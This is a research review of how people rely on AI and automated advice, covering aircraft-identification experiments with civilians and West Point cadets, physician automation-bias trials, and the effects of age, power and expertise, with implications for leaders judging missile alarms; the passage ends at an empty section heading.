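A leader who has used AI for years might know when to doubt it, or might follow it out of habit. Horowitz and Kahn studied how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. They ran the survey in 2022 and, with a colleague, gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025. Unlike the Israeli personnel who judged strikes, participants gave a first answer before they saw any advice, so the researchers could see who changed their minds.

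### The task

Participants learned to distinguish their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit, and found out after each one whether they were right. Then they identified ten more, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. An obstruction hid part of the aircraft, and in the harder rounds it could hide one of the three features completely.

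After each answer, a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, labeled the aircraft friendly or hostile. The instructions described the team member as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. Participants then saw their first answer again and chose whether to keep it. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer was final.

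The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time, no matter how well tested the adviser was supposed to be. Participants didn't know this.

Members of the public correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Many had evidently not learned to tell the aircraft apart, or weren't trying. They had little reason to prefer their own answers to those of a well-tested system, so many of the people who followed wrong advice were behaving sensibly.

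People changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This fits the idea that people easily abandon a first answer they had little time to form. But the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the shorter time limit.

### Measuring AI background

After the ten rounds, participants answered questions that Horowitz and Kahn combined into an index of AI background, running from 0 to 1:

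AI background = 0.4 × familiarity + 0.4 × experience + 0.2 × knowledge

Familiarity covered how much people had heard or read about AI, and whether they had studied or worked with it. Experience covered programming, and whether people had used products such as translation apps and recognised that these contained AI. Two quiz questions measured knowledge.

Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, which is why knowledge had the smallest weight. The wording of the quiz may partly explain this, because an expert could reasonably hesitate over both questions. One asked what types of AI there are, and the best available answer was supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, which an engineer would call types of machine learning. The other asked people to tick every correct statement about AI, and one of the statements was that researchers think AI could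 eventually emulate the human mind.

The index does not test whether a person can tell when a particular system is likely to be wrong. A defence minister who writes software as a hobby and follows AI news would score well even without knowing what causes false alarms in a missile-warning system.

### The curve

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about the right amount. They based this prediction on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

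The table gives their estimates of how often people changed their answer after advice from the AI, with other characteristics held constant.

| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity alone | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience alone | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge alone | 22% | 25% | 16% |

These rates include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, which happened about half the time because the advice was random. If hardly anyone changed an answer that the AI had confirmed, people switched in about 40% of disagreements at the bottom of the index, 50% where switching peaked and 32% at the top.

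The fall at the top is much less certain than the rise before it. The estimates for the whole index come from a formula in which AI background changes the logarithm of the odds of switching by this amount:

1.289 × index − 1.547 × index²

The formula peaks at an index of about 0.42, but three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so for most people more AI background went with more switching. The 16% figure matches the formula at a score of 1, which nobody had. At the highest recorded scores, just under 0.9, the formula gives about 19%, almost the same as at the lowest scores.

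Few people can have scored near that high, since the average was 0.23 and the standard deviation 0.15. A formula with a squared term also has to turn down eventually once it starts to flatten, even if people's actual reliance would have levelled off. The raw averages peak earlier, at a score of about 0.2, and fall after about 0.31, but they still depend on a small number of people with the highest scores.

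These percentages are also only switching rates, so they do not show automation bias at the peak (25%) or good judgement at the top (16%).

A figure in the appendix comes closer to measuring calibrated reliance. Among people who got fewer than three practice aircraft right, it shows how often changes to their answers corrected a mistake rather than introduced one. This share rose from around 50% among those with the least AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most. Those with more background may have known better when to listen to the AI, or simply been better at identifying the aircraft.

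### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 civilians from the 2022 survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They recruited the cadets by email from a compulsory course in international relations, offering bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total, and 45% of those they contacted completed the survey.

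The researchers had two opposing predictions. Officers might defer to AI because modern war demands quick decisions, or their training might make them more careful.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average AI background (each part weighted equally) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after any advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
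| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last two rows describe the same mistakes. Civilians followed wrong AI advice in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0%), and cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9%). Those totals include rounds in which the AI was right, when this mistake was impossible. If the AI was wrong in half the rounds, civilians followed it in about 143 of 796 (18%) and cadets in about 20 of 258 (8%). These rates are very close to the adjusted figures, which account for attitudes to AI, AI background, practice score, age and sex. A commander estimating how often a junior officer will pass on the AI's false identifications would do better to use the 8% than the 3.9%.

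This comparison probably understates the difference between civilians and cadets. Wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right, and cadets probably started with more right answers. If both groups were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, wrong advice from the AI led civilians to abandon about 35% of their right answers and cadets about 10%.

### Counting rejected advice

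Kahn and colleagues also report that civilians rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of rounds and cadets in 44.4%. They conclude that the two groups were about equally averse to algorithms, and that both were far more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. Neither conclusion is reliable, because of how the researchers appear to have counted.

The 45.1% is 718 rounds out of 1,592. The 702 civilians each played five easier rounds, and about 45% of those rounds included AI advice. That makes about 1,580 rounds with AI advice of any kind, so 1,592 must be the total. The AI was right in only about 796 of them. If civilians rejected its advice in 718 of those 796 rounds, they started with the wrong answer at least 90% of the time, although they did no worse than chance in practice.

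The more likely explanation is that the 718 include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the person switched to match it, which excluded anyone who already agreed with it. The supplement does not break the results down by first answer, so it can't confirm this explanation.

This could hide a real difference between the groups. Assuming again that first answers were as accurate as during practice, civilians would start with 48 wrong answers and cadets with 23 in 100 rounds where the AI was right. If each group kept about 90% of its answers, as the reported counts imply, civilians would have corrected about 10 of their 48 mistakes and cadets about 11 of their 23. The cadets would then have been much less averse to good advice. These numbers are rough because they are very sensitive to how often the AI was right, but the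 data may well support the researchers' original prediction that cadets would show less aversion.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) avoids the problem by counting only cases where the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer. When participants were wrong and the AI was right, those with experience of AI switched 47.1% of the time, and those without it switched 51.0% of the time. So people kept about half of the mistakes the AI could have corrected, and experience of AI did not help.

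### Training, skill or selection

The press took the West Point results as good news about training. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), overstates what the study can show. Kahn and colleagues did not assign cadets to trained and untrained groups, and they say they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and one result suggests that they paid attention to how good the adviser was. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The civilians' rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. All four rates are about half what the paper's summary table would suggest, and the paper does not explain why. The description was useless in this experiment, but the cadets could not have known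 that, and such information would matter in a real command post.

Other results count against AI education as the main cause. Cadets switched about 46% less often than civilians when the adviser was an AI, and about 45% less often when it was a human analyst. If learning about the weaknesses of AI were the main cause, the gap should have been larger with the AI adviser.

AI background didn't predict who followed wrong advice, either. Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets are further along the 2022 curve, past the point where people trust AI too much. That fits the raw averages but not the fitted formula. With the original weights, the average cadet would score about 0.39, close to the formula's peak, and the formula would predict almost the same switching for cadets (25%) as for civilians (24%). The later analysis tested only for a straight-line effect of AI background, so it could have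 missed a curved one. But cadets made fewer errors than civilians with the same AI background, so something other than that background set them apart.

Skill at the task is an obvious possible explanation, because it could lead people with the same opinion of AI to respond to it differently. Suppose a civilian and a cadet both believe the AI is right 75% of the time, and each judges their own ability by their practice score. When the AI disagrees with their first answers, the civilian should be only 27% sure of theirs and should switch, while the cadet should still be 53% sure and should keep theirs.

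The data only modestly support this explanation. In the 2022 survey, switching after AI advice fell by 1.1 percentage points for each extra practice aircraft that people identified correctly, which would account for less than two points of the nine-point gap in overall switching. The adjusted comparison also controlled for practice scores. But five aircraft are too few to measure skill well, since someone who guesses has a 19% chance of getting at least four right, so adjusting for the score removes only part of the difference in ability.

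The two groups may also have differed in effort. The cadets were asked to take part by the director of their own course, while the civilians were members of the public taking a survey. The civilians' near-chance score on untimed practice pictures suggests that some were answering without trying.

The groups also differed in other ways. All the cadets had been admitted to a selective academy, while the civilians came from nine countries, including China, Russia and Japan. The adjusted comparison did not control for nationality.

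The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets answered in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because identifying aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and because the average person still knows little about AI. But they attribute some of the cadets' higher scores to three more years of exposure to AI tools. If that exposure affected the cadets, it presumably affected civilians of the same age too. Young Americans surveyed in 2025 might have answered more like the cadets, or might have trusted the AI even more.

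The academy could run a better test cheaply by giving the task to new cadets when they arrive, teaching a randomly chosen half of them about automation bias before the rest, and testing everyone again. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", so it would be worth knowing which part of the training works before anyone copies it.

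### Teaching people about AI

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested training more directly, though with high school seniors rather than soldiers. They gave a randomly chosen group of the students a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and the text did not significantly reduce this. According to a summary from the University of Warwick, it made students ignore more of the correct ones. A briefing with the same effect on ministers would leave them believing about as many false alarms and dismissing more real ones.

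Longer training does not fully protect people from automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations for each. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the average loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points.

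About 70% of the doctors chose to look at ChatGPT's recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Because all the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. There was also no group without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from believing bad advice.

Practice may teach more than explanation does. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a two-hour workshop improved how middle-school pupils managed their use of a chatbot in a science task, at least in the short term. It recommends teaching pupils to question and check AI's answers as well as teaching them how AI works. The workshop can't be fairly compared with Puppart and Aru's text because middle-school pupils and final-year students differ too much, but a drill in which officials must catch planted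 errors seems more likely to help than a lecture on neural networks.

### Literacy and confidence

Knowing more about AI may mainly make people more confident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people of every skill level overestimated how well they had done with ChatGPT's help, and those with more AI literacy overestimated more. A minister who is proud of using AI well may therefore be less likely than others to suspect that an AI-assisted assessment is wrong.

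Overconfidence can also lead people to reject AI advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overrated their own competence ignored advice they should have taken. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in the first answer was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation. This resistance is useful if confident people tend to be right, but when the researchers added explanations to the AI's predictions, people became more confident without becoming more accurate.

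*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) contradicts Horowitz and Kahn about people with moderate or high familiarity with AI. According to the paper, novices reject AI, people with moderate AI literacy have the best-calibrated trust, and very heavy users may over-rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn place over-reliance at moderate familiarity and good calibration at high familiarity.

Both could be partly right if using AI and understanding it have different effects. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* cites a study in which general digital literacy raised trust in medical AI while AI literacy lowered it. The separate curves from the 2022 survey weakly suggest a similar difference. People with the most familiarity switched slightly more often than those with the least (22% against 19%), while people with the most knowledge switched less often than those with the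 least (16% against 22%). Too few people were at the top to draw firm conclusions, but an index that combines familiarity and knowledge could easily hide such a difference. For example, a president who talks to a chatbot every day and one who once trained as an engineer might get the same score but behave quite differently.

Questionnaires make this harder to determine because many ask people to rate themselves. The 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) gave themselves an average of 5.17 out of 7 on statements such as being able to use AI skilfully in their daily work. Someone who trusts AI too much could honestly give the same rating.

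### Knowing the subject

Knowledge of the task itself seems to give some protection against wrong AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged tutoring decisions with labels from an AI. When the label was wrong, tutors answered incorrectly 66.0% of the time and the public 75.5%. The two groups did not differ significantly on the same questions without AI suggestions, so the tutors' small advantage may have come from resisting bad advice rather than from finding the answer.

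The mammogram experiment suggests that only extensive expertise gives much protection against wrong AI advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the accuracy of moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% to 24.8% when the AI was wrong, nearly as low as that of beginners. Only the most experienced radiologists did noticeably better.

People who know little gain most from good advice, so it is hard to simply tell them to be more sceptical. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) found that medical students benefited most from AI where their own diagnoses were weakest, but did not reliably distinguish helpful advice from harmful advice. A new head of government in a first nuclear alert is similarly least able to judge advice when they most need it.

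One remedy is to tell people which recommendations to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors who had already had AI training. All could consult ChatGPT on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on how accurate three other AI models from different developers rated the recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they got both kinds of information, it is unclear which one helped.

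This improvement came on top of training and required no extra knowledge of AI from the doctors. However, it depended on the other three models detecting the mistakes in ChatGPT's recommendations. That is feasible when someone has planted an error in a written case, but much harder when a faulty sensor has sent the same false missile track to every system.

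## Age and reliance on automated advice

Many participants in experiments on automated advice are much younger than the leaders researchers want to apply the results to. Skitka's participants were students, and the West Point study compared cadets with civilians no older than 25. Most of the war-college officers in Lushenko's survey were between 36 and 55, and heads of government are rarely under 36.

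Age could increase or decrease reliance on automated advice. Checking an automated system means holding one piece of information in mind while looking for another. This ability, called working memory, declines with age, so an older leader might accept an alarm that a younger one would check. But an older leader might distrust a technology that arrived late in their life, or know from long experience when an alarm is probably false.

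### Checking an alarm while doing something else

Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding reliance on automation*, studied how 60 younger and 60 older adults used an alarm in a simulated combine harvester. *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, an earlier dissertation by Sanchez (2006), gives the details. Participants had to keep a drifting square inside a box while avoiding deer. The alarm warned them of deer but was wrong on 11 of 240 occasions. They could rely on the alarm or press the space bar to check for themselves, which took attention away from the square.

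The system mainly raised false alarms for half the participants and mainly missed deer for the other half. It is sensible to check when the alarm sounds if the system often raises false alarms, and when it is silent if the system often misses deer. Both age groups learned to do this, but the older adults took longer.

The older adults also relied less on alarms, although they rated the system as more reliable and trustworthy than the younger adults did. Their reluctance shrank considerably when they had time to build trust, so Sanchez thinks they were slower to learn what kinds of mistakes the system made, rather than averse to using it.

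The older adults' extra checking did not make them more accurate. They avoided deer that weren't there more often than the younger adults did, and when the system was prone to misses, they also failed to avoid real deer more often. They were also worse at keeping the square in the box, perhaps partly because they spent more time checking. A leader who demands a second reading of every alarm may look careful but still be bad at telling which alarms are false.

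Older adults can also benefit too little from good advice. In *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003) asked 45 young and 45 elderly adults to screen X-ray images of luggage. Some participants had an automated aid that flagged 90% of the bags containing a target, but also 25% of the others. The aid improved only the younger group's sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell bags with a target from bags without one, although both groups thought it equally reliable.

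McCarley and colleagues suggest that the older participants used the aid too little. They could also have used it at the wrong times, for example by following it on clear images and ignoring it on blurred ones. Showing the recommendation before or after the image made little difference to either group. This is slight evidence against the idea that whatever comes first has the most influence, though people can see an image first without committing to an answer.

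Pak, McLaughlin and colleagues (2016) wrote in *The effect of individual differences in working memory in older adults* that weaker working memory was a leading but untested explanation for why older people over-rely on automation. If that explanation were correct, older people with better working memory should cope better when automation fails. In their experiment, better working memory helped older adults when the automation was right, but they all did poorly when it was wrong, regardless of working memory. A good working memory may therefore not be enough to protect an older leader from a false alarm.

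### Trust after a failure

Younger people seem to lower their trust more when they hear that a machine has failed. For *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, Pak, Rovira and colleagues gave students, West Point cadets and older adults 16 short stories about everyday devices. In one, a weather radio warned a rancher about a storm more than 500 miles away. Participants rated how much the person in each story should trust the device, on a scale from 1 to 7.

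| | Device worked | Device failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 59 students (average age 18.8) | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| 53 cadets (average age 19.5) | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 36 older adults (average age 70.5) | 5.0 | 4.9 |

Only the students trusted the failed devices significantly less. The older adults' scores fit the idea that people find it harder to keep track of a machine's errors as they age, but the cadets were about as young as the students and didn't lower their trust significantly either. Pak and colleagues suggest that cadets learn from military culture to treat automation as a teammate. Cadets may not learn this consistently, since those who identified aircraft in 2025 followed a well-tested adviser more than an untested one.

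Each device appeared in only one story, so the comparison between working and failed devices is also a comparison between different devices. The older adults' ratings differed widely by type of device, averaging 6.3 for transport technology and 3.8 for health technology. An older leader might similarly trust a radar network and distrust a chatbot, regardless of how well either has performed.

*Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019), which also used written scenarios, found no overall age difference in trust, but younger adults lost more trust when the car failed. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* (2022), participants encountered simulations of the signals automated cars use to communicate with pedestrians. Elderly participants rated their trust in the signals at 5.17 on average, compared with 4.29 for younger participants.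 Across both groups, trust rose from 4.75 to 5.32 after the signals worked and fell to 4.04 after they malfunctioned.

A 2004 experiment that Sanchez describes found the opposite of the studies that used stories. Participants worked with an aid that was right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. Older adults trusted it less at 60% than at 80%, while younger adults' ratings at those two levels did not differ. The less reliable aid also hurt the older adults' performance on a second task. These participants had to do extra work whenever the aid was unreliable, unlike people who only read about a rancher's faulty radio. Older people may notice unreliability most when it makes more work for them.

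Research on trust in other people has found a similar failure to react to bad signs. Bailey and Leon (2019), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of age-related differences in trust*, combined 38 data sets and found that older adults were on average more trusting than young adults, by 0.22 standard deviations (the effect size g). If trust follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen older adult would be more trusting than a random young adult about 56% of the time, so age is a weak guide to how trusting any one person is.

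The age difference in trust was larger when signs of someone's trustworthiness were bad (0.33) or neutral (0.31) than when they were good (0.15, not significant). It also depended on how researchers measured trust. When the signs were neutral, older adults reported more trust than young adults but did not behave more trustingly.

These results may not apply to machines. Trusting a stranger involves guessing whether they mean well, which people practise all their lives. A missile-warning system has no intentions to guess at, so the main question is how often it is wrong. If the system is new, an older person has had no more chance to learn this than a younger one. Trusting a chatbot that writes like a person may be closer to trusting a stranger.

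### Age and advice from AI

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested what happens when a chatbot contradicts people. Fifty-six university students aged 19 to 28 and 74 adults aged 65 to 83 each judged two dilemmas about a runaway trolley about to kill five people. In one, they could divert it onto a track where it would kill one person. In the other, they could stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge. A leader deciding whether to shoot down a hijacked airliner faces a similar choice.

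After giving their answers, participants watched a video of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite view, read the argument aloud and judged again. In the switch dilemma, 39% of the older adults reversed their judgement, compared with 23% of the students. In the footbridge dilemma, the figures were 41% and 32%.

The age difference across both dilemmas was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the experiment was too small to settle the matter. The researchers estimated that it could reliably detect only an odds ratio of about 3.5 or more, and older adults' odds of reversing were about 2.1 times higher in the first dilemma and 1.4 times higher in the second. On a finer measure, how far people moved along a six-point scale, older adults changed significantly more in the switch dilemma.

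Surprisingly, the older adults changed their first answers at least as readily, even though they had been more confident in them. This pattern doesn't suggest that older people cling to their first opinions. It doesn't show automation bias either, because the dilemmas have no correct answer. Some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with AI, since no group heard the same arguments from a person or simply answered twice.

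*Algorithm, expert, or both?* (2025) found that older people relied less on algorithmic advice. For each extra year of age, people were 0.36 percentage points less likely to change their decision after seeing the advice. A 30-year age gap would make a difference of about 11 points, roughly the same as being 22 points more confident on a 100-point scale. In *But it sounded confident* (2026), an experiment on medical advice from chatbots, age had no significant association with trust. Accuracy mattered far more, as people rated inaccurate advice about two points lower.

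These results are hard to reconcile. Older adults may resist a bare recommendation but give more weight to a reasoned argument, as in the trolley experiment. If so, an older minister might ignore a risk score but change course after reading a chatbot's well-written memo with the same conclusion. Researchers could test this by giving people of different ages the same advice with and without an argument.

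Surveys of attitudes disagree even more about age and trust in AI. *Generative AI use before medical visits* (2026), a survey of 1,044 people in Poland recruited through social media, reported that trust in AI averaged 4.21 out of 5 among people aged 25 to 34 who used it for health questions, and 1.76 among those aged 65 and over. In the United States, *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) found that the youngest adults were the least trusting. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, showed 1,485 people a simulated chatbot's answers to 20 questions about cooking, travel, careers, illnesses and medicines.

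Participants aged 18 to 26 rated the chatbot as less trustworthy than the average participant did, those aged 43 to 57 rated it as more trustworthy, and those aged 58 to 77 were close to the average. The youngest and oldest groups gave below-average ratings for the accuracy of individual answers, while the two groups in between gave above-average ones. Based on these results, a 50-year-old defence minister would probably be more impressed by a chatbot's answers than a 70-year-old president or a 25-year-old aide.

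The Polish survey asked people about their trust in AI, while the American participants had just read specific answers. Older people might be wary of AI in general and still find a particular answer convincing. Cohn and colleagues list two earlier studies as finding that younger adults trusted technology more than older adults did and five as finding the opposite, but one of those five, the self-driving study, found no overall difference.

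### Ageing, generation and expertise

A leader of 70 differs from an aide of 30 in at least three relevant ways. The leader's memory and speed of thought have probably declined, and the leader grew up with different technology and has decades more practice at the job. Each difference would call for a different response. If memory is the problem, displays should be simpler, and if the technology is unfamiliar, practice should help. If older leaders are sceptical because they know their subject, they may not need a remedy at all.

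A single survey cannot separate ageing from generation because of simple arithmetic:

age = year of survey − year of birth

Everyone who is 70 in 2026 was born in about 1956, so the effects of ageing are hard to separate from those of upbringing. Cohn and colleagues tried to distinguish them by testing whether exact age or generation, such as Generation Z or the baby boomers, better predicted each rating. Generation fitted the trustworthiness ratings better, but the generations are four age bands. If bands fit better than a straight line, trust does not rise or fall steadily with age, and this could be true whether the cause is ageing or upbringing.

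Repeating the survey years later only partly solves the problem. Suppose that in 2026, 40-year-old officials switch to an AI's answer in 30% of disagreements and 60-year-old officials do so in 50%. The table shows what researchers might find in 2046.

| Cause of the difference in 2026 | Aged 40 in 2046 | Aged 60 in 2046 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ageing | 30% | 50% |
| Generation, with each new generation switching less | 10% | 30% |
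| Ageing, while everyone also becomes more sceptical of AI | 10% | 30% |

If the 60-year-olds of 2046 still switch in 50% of disagreements, ageing is the likely cause. If they switch in 30%, they may have kept the habits of their generation, or they may have become more reliant with age while the whole population became less so. The last two rows are identical, so further surveys could not distinguish these two explanations if both trends continued at the same pace.

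It is more practical to measure the factors that tend to vary with age, such as experience and memory. Researchers could recruit officials of many ages, including some who joined late in life, so that they could compare a 55-year-old with two years in the job to one with 30. Everyone would take a memory test and report their experience with AI. To test the effect of memory directly, researchers could ask a random half of the younger officials to remember a long number while judging the advice. If this made them respond like the older officials, memory would be a plausible cause of the age difference.

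Researchers can easily mistake the effects of expertise for the effects of age. Sanchez found that people who had operated farm vehicles relied less on a harvester's alarms than people who had not, and that older adults relied less on them than younger adults. Older career officers have usually served longer, so if they doubted alarms, a researcher could not tell whether age or experience was responsible.

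### Whether familiarity removes the age difference

Older people have usually had less practice with AI. In the trolley experiment, 84% of the students had used a chatbot before, compared with 12% of the older adults. This gap may be closing. Cerino, Felts and colleagues surveyed 1,008 Americans aged 18 to 96 for *Older Adults' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence as a Source of Advice* (2025), and their preliminary results show that most older adults had some familiarity with AI.

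Tamura and colleagues found that neither having used a chatbot nor general trust in AI predicted who would reverse a judgement. In the switch dilemma, older adults were more likely than students to reverse theirs, even after the researchers adjusted for chatbot use, IQ and other characteristics. This is only weak evidence that familiarity does not explain the age difference, because the analysis relied on little more than 18 people to distinguish the two: nine students who had never used a chatbot and nine older adults who had. Tamura and colleagues also warn that their design cannot separate age from familiarity.

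Adjusting for IQ doesn't rule out ageing as an explanation either. An IQ score compares people with others of their own age, so a 75-year-old and a 20-year-old can both score 100 even though the younger one thinks faster. Among the older adults, those who reversed their footbridge judgement had scored lower on nine of the ten mental tests, but there was no such pattern for the switch dilemma.

In the Polish survey, people who used AI more often or had stronger digital skills trusted it more. But the correlation between age and trust was −0.76 both in the whole sample and among people who had used AI for health questions. So having used AI at all did not remove the age difference, though more regular use might. In the chatbot experiment on medical advice, neither age nor previous use significantly affected trust.

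Yes-or-no questions about past use measure familiarity crudely, because someone who once asked a chatbot for a recipe and someone who uses one every day would both answer yes. The curve in the aircraft survey also suggests that reliance does not simply rise or fall with AI background, so a yes-or-no question could easily miss the effect.

Practice with a particular system may matter more than familiarity with AI in general. In the harvester experiment, older adults became more willing to rely on alarms as they gained experience with the system, and they learned its weaknesses within about an hour. They received repeated feedback on the alarms during the session, but leaders rarely get such feedback.

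### From older volunteers to older leaders

The older people in these studies were not chosen to resemble leaders. Of the 74 in the trolley experiment, 26 had no education beyond high school and three had been to graduate school. People who reach high office may have kept more of their mental speed than others their age, or may be more used to rejecting advice. Senior executives are a closer comparison in that respect.

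Many of the experiments also compare only people in their late teens and twenties with people over 65, while most of the officers in Lushenko's survey were between those ages. A 50-year-old's reliance on automated advice may not fall halfway between that of the two groups, since the middle age groups in the American chatbot study gave the highest accuracy ratings.

A leader also has staff to do much of the work that older participants found hard. A duty officer, who may be 28, monitors warning systems while handling other tasks, so for many alarms the officer's age may matter more than the president's. Staff can pass on their own mistakes, but they can also remember which reports contradicted each other and look up how often a system has been wrong.

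That help may shrink when time is short. With ten minutes to respond to an alarm, a leader might have to listen to a briefing, speak to an ally by phone and judge a system's report at nearly the same time, which is much more like driving the harvester. Sanchez observed in 2006 that studies comparing age groups had rarely varied workload, so it is unclear how much a heavier workload would increase any effect of age.

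## Whether leaders behave like the people studied

Most of the evidence on how people use AI advice comes from students, members of the public and clinicians, and the soldiers studied were rarely senior. A president has more power and political experience than these people, and more to answer for if a decision goes wrong. Most advice also reaches a president through staff. Power and experience could make leaders rely too little on AI advice, and accountability could make them check it more carefully.

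### Power

People who feel powerful give less weight to advice, as See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) found in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*. In one of their four studies, 254 adults looked at photographs of three jars of coins and estimated how much money each held. They then wrote for about two minutes about a time when they had power, a time when they lacked it, or their recent meals. Finally, they could revise their estimates after seeing some that supposedly came from another participant but were actually the right answers, rounded to the nearest dollar.

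People who had written about having power weighted the advice at 0.19, compared with 0.26 for those who wrote about meals and 0.28 for those who wrote about lacking power. If a minister first thought an adversary had 60 missiles ready and an adviser said 200, these weights would give final estimates of 87, 96 and 99. Power made some difference, but all three groups made little use of excellent advice.

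The powerful and powerless groups rated the adviser about equally accurate. The powerful group was simply more confident in its own estimates.

In another of the studies, 126 students estimated university tuition fees and received advice of varying quality. The powerful group's final estimates were wrong by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for the powerless group. See and colleagues describe the powerful group as less accurate, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086). They have better evidence that power led people to make poor use of advice. If participants had always averaged their own estimate with the adviser's, the average error would have fallen by $1,542 in the powerful group and $498 in the powerless group, a statistically significant difference.

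Writing about a memory of power is a poor substitute for holding office, and the pattern was weaker among people with actual authority. See and colleagues asked 208 people about to start business school to rate their power at work, and asked their co-workers how open each person was to advice. The correlation was only −0.09, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the person's sex, how long the co-workers had known them and whether the person seemed to be a good leader.

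All of this advice came from people rather than machines, and participants always answered before seeing it. See and colleagues suggest that power might matter less if the advice came first, because powerful people would not yet have an answer to feel confident about. If so, a president who sees an AI system's assessment before forming a view may be as easy to anchor as anyone else. Once a president has decided, though, the assessment may be less likely to sway them than the experiments suggest.

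### Expertise and confidence

Experts also seem to give algorithms less weight. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. These professionals worked in national security, according to NSI's *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (2019), a summary of a briefing by Logg.

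The professionals may have given other people's advice as little weight as they gave the algorithm's. If so, their problem was too much faith in their own forecasts rather than distrust of machines, and replacing the algorithm with a human adviser would not have helped.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident in their judgements, and especially prone to false positives, or judging things true when they were not.

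Overconfidence can keep good advice from changing a leader's mind, even if the leader updates on it correctly. Suppose the evidence justifies being 70% sure of an attack, and the warning system from the earlier example reports no attack. A leader who started at 70% should fall to 50%, while one who started at 95% on the same evidence should fall only to 89%. The second leader handled the report properly but was too confident before it arrived. An experiment that measured only how the leaders used the advice would not detect that mistake.

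Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgements, whereas a text about how ChatGPT works did not protect students from its errors. Teaching leaders how often their own confident judgements are wrong may therefore do more good than teaching them about AI, although an exercise cannot show whether the lesson would last until a crisis.

Hood (2023), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, found that people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms. Experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI system explained its recommendations better. They also said they relied on it more, but they did not. Their accuracy may have risen because they became better at choosing which recommendations to follow.

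### Having to answer for the decision

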